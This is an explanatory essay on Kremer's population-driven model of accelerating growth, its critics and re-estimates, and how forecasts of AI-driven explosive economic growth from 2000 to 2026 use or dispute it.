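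Garfinkel then turned to archaeological series that do not depend on the atlas. Archaeologists use radiocarbon to date charcoal, human remains and other deposits, and treat the number of deposits from each period as a rough guide to population size. Most of the resulting graphs show a sudden burst of growth, which the archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming, and in many of them population then levels off or declines. Over the few thousand years around such a burst, population grew on average about as fast as it did between AD 1 and 1500, according to standard estimates. But Garfinkel read these patterns from published graphs without analysing the data statistically, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that the series are almost useless for this question.

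He concluded that a single change in the pace of growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He leaned towards the single change for reasons beyond the population figures. Britain industrialised first, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. North and South Korea have grown at very different rates for reasons that have nothing to do with the number of inventors. Before people could use coal on a large scale, almost all their energy came from plants, which limited how much they could produce.

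Kremer's model does not predict that the more populous country will advance faster when countries exchange ideas, so the comparison with China does not refute it. Kremer also objected to theories with a sudden break, because they rarely predict when the break will come and they treat most of history as stagnation despite the wheel, the plough and the compass. But his model does not explain why industrialisation began in Britain, which is what historians who emphasise trade, wages or energy are trying to explain.

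In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, since a 50% error in the population of AD 1 could remove the apparent acceleration. He argued that the rest of the evidence for acceleration still holds without them, because growth was clearly faster after 1500 than over the preceding ten thousand years and kept accelerating in the centuries with the best data. He added that a model with several separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

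Christiano thinks doublings matter more than years, because he expects growth to accelerate after some number of doublings. By Kremer's figures and the UN's, population doubled nearly seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500, and has doubled more than four times since. By that measure, much of the evidence comes from the last five centuries. Garfinkel answered that this evidence cannot distinguish between the two views, because a change that took a few hundred years to spread around the world would also look like a gradual acceleration. The arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, a one-off event, may also have raised growth after 1500.

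In the same discussion, the economist David Roodman, who had built his own model of long-run growth in world output, objected that Garfinkel had concentrated too much on whether b equals 1, when what matters is whether it is above 0. If b is 0.5, the growth rate rises by about 41 per cent each time the population doubles, and the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date. Garfinkel agreed. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 for the data up to 1700 excludes strict proportionality but allows both a substantial acceleration and none at all.

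Roodman also defended Kremer's statistics. If a curve has the wrong shape, its errors tend to come in runs, too high for a long stretch and then too low. Kremer, unlike most people who have fitted curves to this history, checked for such runs. The Durbin–Watson statistic is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated. Kremer obtained 1.10 for his main regression and 0.84 for the weighted version, which suggests that errors of the same sign clustered. He thought a break at 200 BC might be responsible, and found a value of 1.73 when he used only the period from 200 BC to the 1960s. Roodman considers it quite plausible that growth accelerated in separate episodes.

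### The 2025 re-estimate

The physicist Victor Yakovenko fitted the whole curve again with newer data. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used a historical database called HYDE for the years before 1800, estimates from the Gapminder foundation for 1800 to 1949, and World Bank figures for 1960 to 2023. He let the growth rate consist of a constant plus a part proportional to population:

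growth rate = 1/T + N/C

While N is small, the constant dominates and growth is almost exponential. As N becomes large, the second part takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. No single pair of values for T and C fitted all of history, so he used one pair up to about 1700 and another from then on. In percentages, with N in billions, his values give

before 1700: growth rate = 0.036 + 0.09 · N

after 1700: growth rate = 0.17 + 0.38 · N

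On this estimate, growth was nearly exponential until about 3000 BC and then accelerated slowly. Around 1693, the effect of each additional billion people became four times as large. From 1700 to 2000, the population followed a nearly perfect hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030, a few years after von Foerster's date.

This supports Garfinkel's view that something changed around the start of industrialisation, and Roodman's view that the growth rate was already rising with population before then. But it is not independent evidence for either, because HYDE draws partly on McEvedy and Jones, as Guinnane notes. Yakovenko gives no margins of error for his values and does not test statistically whether two curves fit better than one. He attributes the change to fossil fuels because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But as Garfinkel had pointed out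 in 2020, coal mattered little until the nineteenth century, so it cannot explain faster growth in the eighteenth.

To describe the slowdown, Yakovenko plotted 1/N, where N is the population. When growth is hyperbolic, 1/N falls in a straight line towards zero, so he added a term that makes it bend back up before it reaches zero. The resulting curve fits the recorded population closely but not its growth rate. His equations put the peak growth rate at roughly 1.6 per cent a year in about 1998, but the actual peak was above 2 per cent and came 35 years earlier.

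The curve is also symmetrical, so population falls as quickly after its peak as it rose before it. It peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and drops to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's estimate had already reached 8.23 billion in 2025. The World Bank figures Yakovenko used are slightly lower, but growth of about 0.8 per cent a year would still have to stop within four years for the peak to come in 2030. He allows that it could come a decade or two later, which would still be more than thirty years before the UN expects it.

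## How forecasts of AI-driven growth use the finding, 2000 to 2026

For most of history, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Since the demographic transition, extra output has no longer added people, though ideas still raise output. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, extra output could buy more AI systems, and this feedback loop would resume.

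In a 2019 essay for general readers, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that growth stopped accelerating around 1960 because industrial societies made up for missing workers with machines, such as tractors, that could not invent anything. An AI system that does research would be able to invent things.

### The loop in equations

Kremer's general research equation covers both situations. With A for technology and p for population, it gives

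growth rate of A = g · p^ψ · A^(φ−1)

Suppose that population grows at a fixed rate n, however rich people become, and that φ is below 1, so that a given number of researchers finds it harder and harder to raise technology by another 1 per cent. More people push the growth rate up, and the rising difficulty pulls it down. The two forces balance when technology grows at

ψn / (1−φ)

Kremer based his estimates of 6/5 for ψ and 2/5 for φ partly on the relationship between population size and growth rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that technology cannot sustain even exponential growth if population is constant.

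Now let machines do all the work. Output is Y = A · K, where K is the stock of capital, including AI systems and robots. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and wear and tear is small enough to ignore, then

growth rate of K = s · A

growth rate of A = g · K^ψ · A^(φ−1)

Capital grows faster as technology improves, whereas population grew at the rate n regardless of technology. The stock of machine researchers therefore grows at an increasing rate. This makes growth accelerate even though ideas still become harder to find (φ is below 1), and output in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date.

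The table shows an example calculated from these equations with Kremer's exponents. In the example, capital is growing by 3 per cent a year and technology by 2 per cent when machines take over.

| Years after machines take over all work | Growth of capital (%) | Growth of technology (%) | Growth of output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 8.8 |
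| 30 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 14 |
| 40 | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| 46 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

All this assumes full automation, with no essential task left to humans and no fixed resource that holds output back. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, relax the last assumption by writing output as A · K^β, where β is below 1 if extra machines run short of something such as land. In the symbols used here, growth then accelerates if

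β + ψ/(1−φ) > 1

The fraction ψ/(1−φ) is the percentage by which technology eventually grows for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. With Kremer's exponents, it is 2. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, based on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the United States, where ideas have become much harder to find. Even with that figure, β only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling the machines has to raise output by more than about 60 per cent.

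The condition for accelerating growth is stricter if the feedback loop runs through software alone. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines a model in which better AI software supplies more research labour, which improves the software further without any new machines. Growth in this model accelerates only if ψ/(1−φ) is above 1. Kremer's exponents meet this condition, while the American figure does not, but neither measures AI research.

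### From population to world output

Once incomes began to rise, population stopped being a good measure of the size of the economy, so forecasters turned to gross world product. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) modelled two million years of world output as three phases of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. For industry, Hanson's preferred model gave a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the world economy was then doubling about every 15 years. He attributed the difference to an unfinished transition from farming to industry.

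Hanson's growth phases fitted the data with an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a hyperbola. In each phase, the economy grew more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. He calculated that after another jump of similar size, the economy would double every one to three weeks.

Hanson suggested that a faster kind of growth may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, so the idea of another jump does not depend on Kremer's loop. His data show that growth rates have changed enormously before, but they contain only two jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. He added a third comparison from the growth of animal brains. His method is a poor guide to when the next jump might come, since it implied that the jump should already have happened, in 1976 or 1996.

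Roodman went back to a single accelerating process and added chance. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he let GWP, written Y, grow according to

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + a random shock

Here s is a constant, δ (delta) allows for losses such as wear and forgotten knowledge, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. A shock such as a plague can delay growth by centuries, because a smaller economy grows more slowly.

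His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends with output of $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 prices. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate rises by about 46 per cent each time output doubles. In half of the model's simulations from 2019 onward, output reaches infinity by 2047. The estimate of that median year has a margin of 16 years either way, assuming that the model is right.

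The projected date is less stable than the margin suggests. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median was 2031, so adding 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years. When he applied the model to population instead of output, the median was 2175. He estimated early output by multiplying population figures from the McEvedy and Jones atlas by incomes close to subsistence. His early output figures therefore depend heavily on the atlas and add little independent evidence to Kremer's.

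In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman tested the model by fitting it to earlier data and comparing its predictions with later output. World output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations fitted to data up to 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also well above the model's predictions. Since 1990, output has been lower than predicted. The model captures the long acceleration in growth but misses both the Industrial Revolution and the steadier growth of recent decades.

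Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might either grow explosively, most plausibly through AI, or shrink. He does not take it literally. The equation assumes that new ideas spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. It also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added them to a related model and let economic activity use them up, output shot upwards and then collapsed.

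### How much the forecasts depend on Kremer

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether gross world product could grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. He took Kremer's ranking of five isolated regions as evidence that larger populations produce faster progress. As counterevidence, he cited Roodman's underestimate of nineteenth-century growth, which fits a single step up in growth better. He also accepted that differences in domesticable plants and animals may explain part of the ranking.

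Davidson concluded that the scale effect probably played an important part in history, but he based his forecast on other arguments too. Models built to explain modern growth also predict an acceleration if machines can replace workers. He argued that even someone who distrusts every model should hesitate to rule out another increase in growth, given how much growth has increased before.

He put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10 per cent, combining a more than 30 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-third chance that it then causes explosive growth. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he and Roodman worked, he also gave at least a 25 per cent chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years. By contrast, all the economists in a survey he cites thought it at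 least 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100, though the survey did not ask about advanced AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". They cite Kremer for the observation that growth accelerated when technology limited population, one of three observations that support their theory. The other two are that growth stopped accelerating when population growth slowed, and that long-run economic growth has never been much faster than the fastest population growth.

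Another of their arguments needs neither Kremer nor any new ideas. If technology stands still but AI systems can do human work, the economy can grow simply by building more of them. By their calculation, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output that the economy invests. From 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power, they put the cost at $15,000, so investing 20 per cent of output would be enough. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, which they consider possible, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Cheaper computing would ease the problem. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which physical work would require.

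Kremer's result gives the forecasts a historical precedent, but they could be right even if he was wrong about the Stone Age. His regression cannot show that AI will be able to replace researchers, or what the exponents would be if it did.

### Steady growth and weak links

Rich countries are a counterexample to accelerating growth. Charles Jones, whose manuscript supplied Kremer's research equation, points out that US growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) nevertheless considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

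Davidson replies to the counterexample that the loop was broken throughout that period. Research effort grew exponentially while ideas became harder to find, and the two roughly offset each other, as in the formula ψn/(1−φ). He gave about a 75 per cent probability to this kind of explanation. But it is incomplete. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. Population growth can explain the steady growth in income only if research effort also kept growing for other reasons, such as more people going into research or more ideas coming from abroad.

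Jones expects growth to accelerate slowly, mainly because of what he calls weak links. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate, and that takes as long as before. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

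In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the gain in output from automation depends heavily on the last tasks left to automate. Suppose machines do some tasks in unlimited quantity, all other workers and equipment move to the remaining share f, and the tasks are moderately hard to substitute for one another. Output then rises by a factor of 1/f². The last column, also calculated from their model, gives this factor if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all.

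| Tasks automated | Output multiplied by | With no substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

Both sides can accept this arithmetic but disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks and how many tasks will always need people. A hundredfold increase over 30 years is growth of about 17 per cent a year, extraordinary but below the usual threshold for explosive growth. The assumption of unlimited machine labour is also generous, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could do the work of at most 100 million people.

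Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure the effect from US history. They found that within individual tasks, machine productivity had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, so the economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk on the paper, about half of past growth came from automation. Yet this automation did not make growth accelerate.

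The resulting forecasts vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a scenario from the paper in which AI makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor replies in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that annual growth will be at least 30 per cent by then, because automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Historical evidence cannot settle this disagreement, because past automation always left people with essential work to do.

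Land and energy could also limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people could build on about a hundred times as much land as they do now and use about a thousand times as much energy. At 30 per cent a year, output grows a hundredfold in under 18 years. If land and energy use rose in proportion to output, explosive growth would be possible only for a short period before it reached these limits.

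### Adding people and adding AI systems

In Kremer's model, the extra people consume the extra output. AI systems are not consumers in that sense, so the extra output has to be worth something to a human population that is barely growing. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI does little to speed up research. They answer that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people would increase output enormously without any new inventions.

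AI systems also have an advantage over people, because a company can train one system and run many copies. But it is uncertain how much additional copies would add to research, since identical systems might tend to have the same ideas. In that case, ψ would be lower for AI systems than for people, and researchers could not estimate the difference from population records.

### The figures so far

US growth figures for 2025 show heavy investment in AI but no clear acceleration in productivity. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, which might have made up for about half of that contribution.

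An early estimate in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth at about 1.9 per cent in 2025, just below its long-run average. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the opposite view, that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and earlier investment was producing returns. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives a measured rate of roughly 2.5 per cent but attributes the apparent technology boom to the business cycle.

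These figures cannot yet settle the argument. A new data centre adds to output while it is being built, whether or not its AI ever replaces a researcher. Weak links would also keep growth modest until machines could do nearly everything, so both Jones and many of his critics would expect ordinary growth at this stage. Even in the earlier example, where machines do all the work from the start, output growth rises only from 5 to 6.4 per cent in the first ten years, and an ordinary boom or recession could hide that change.
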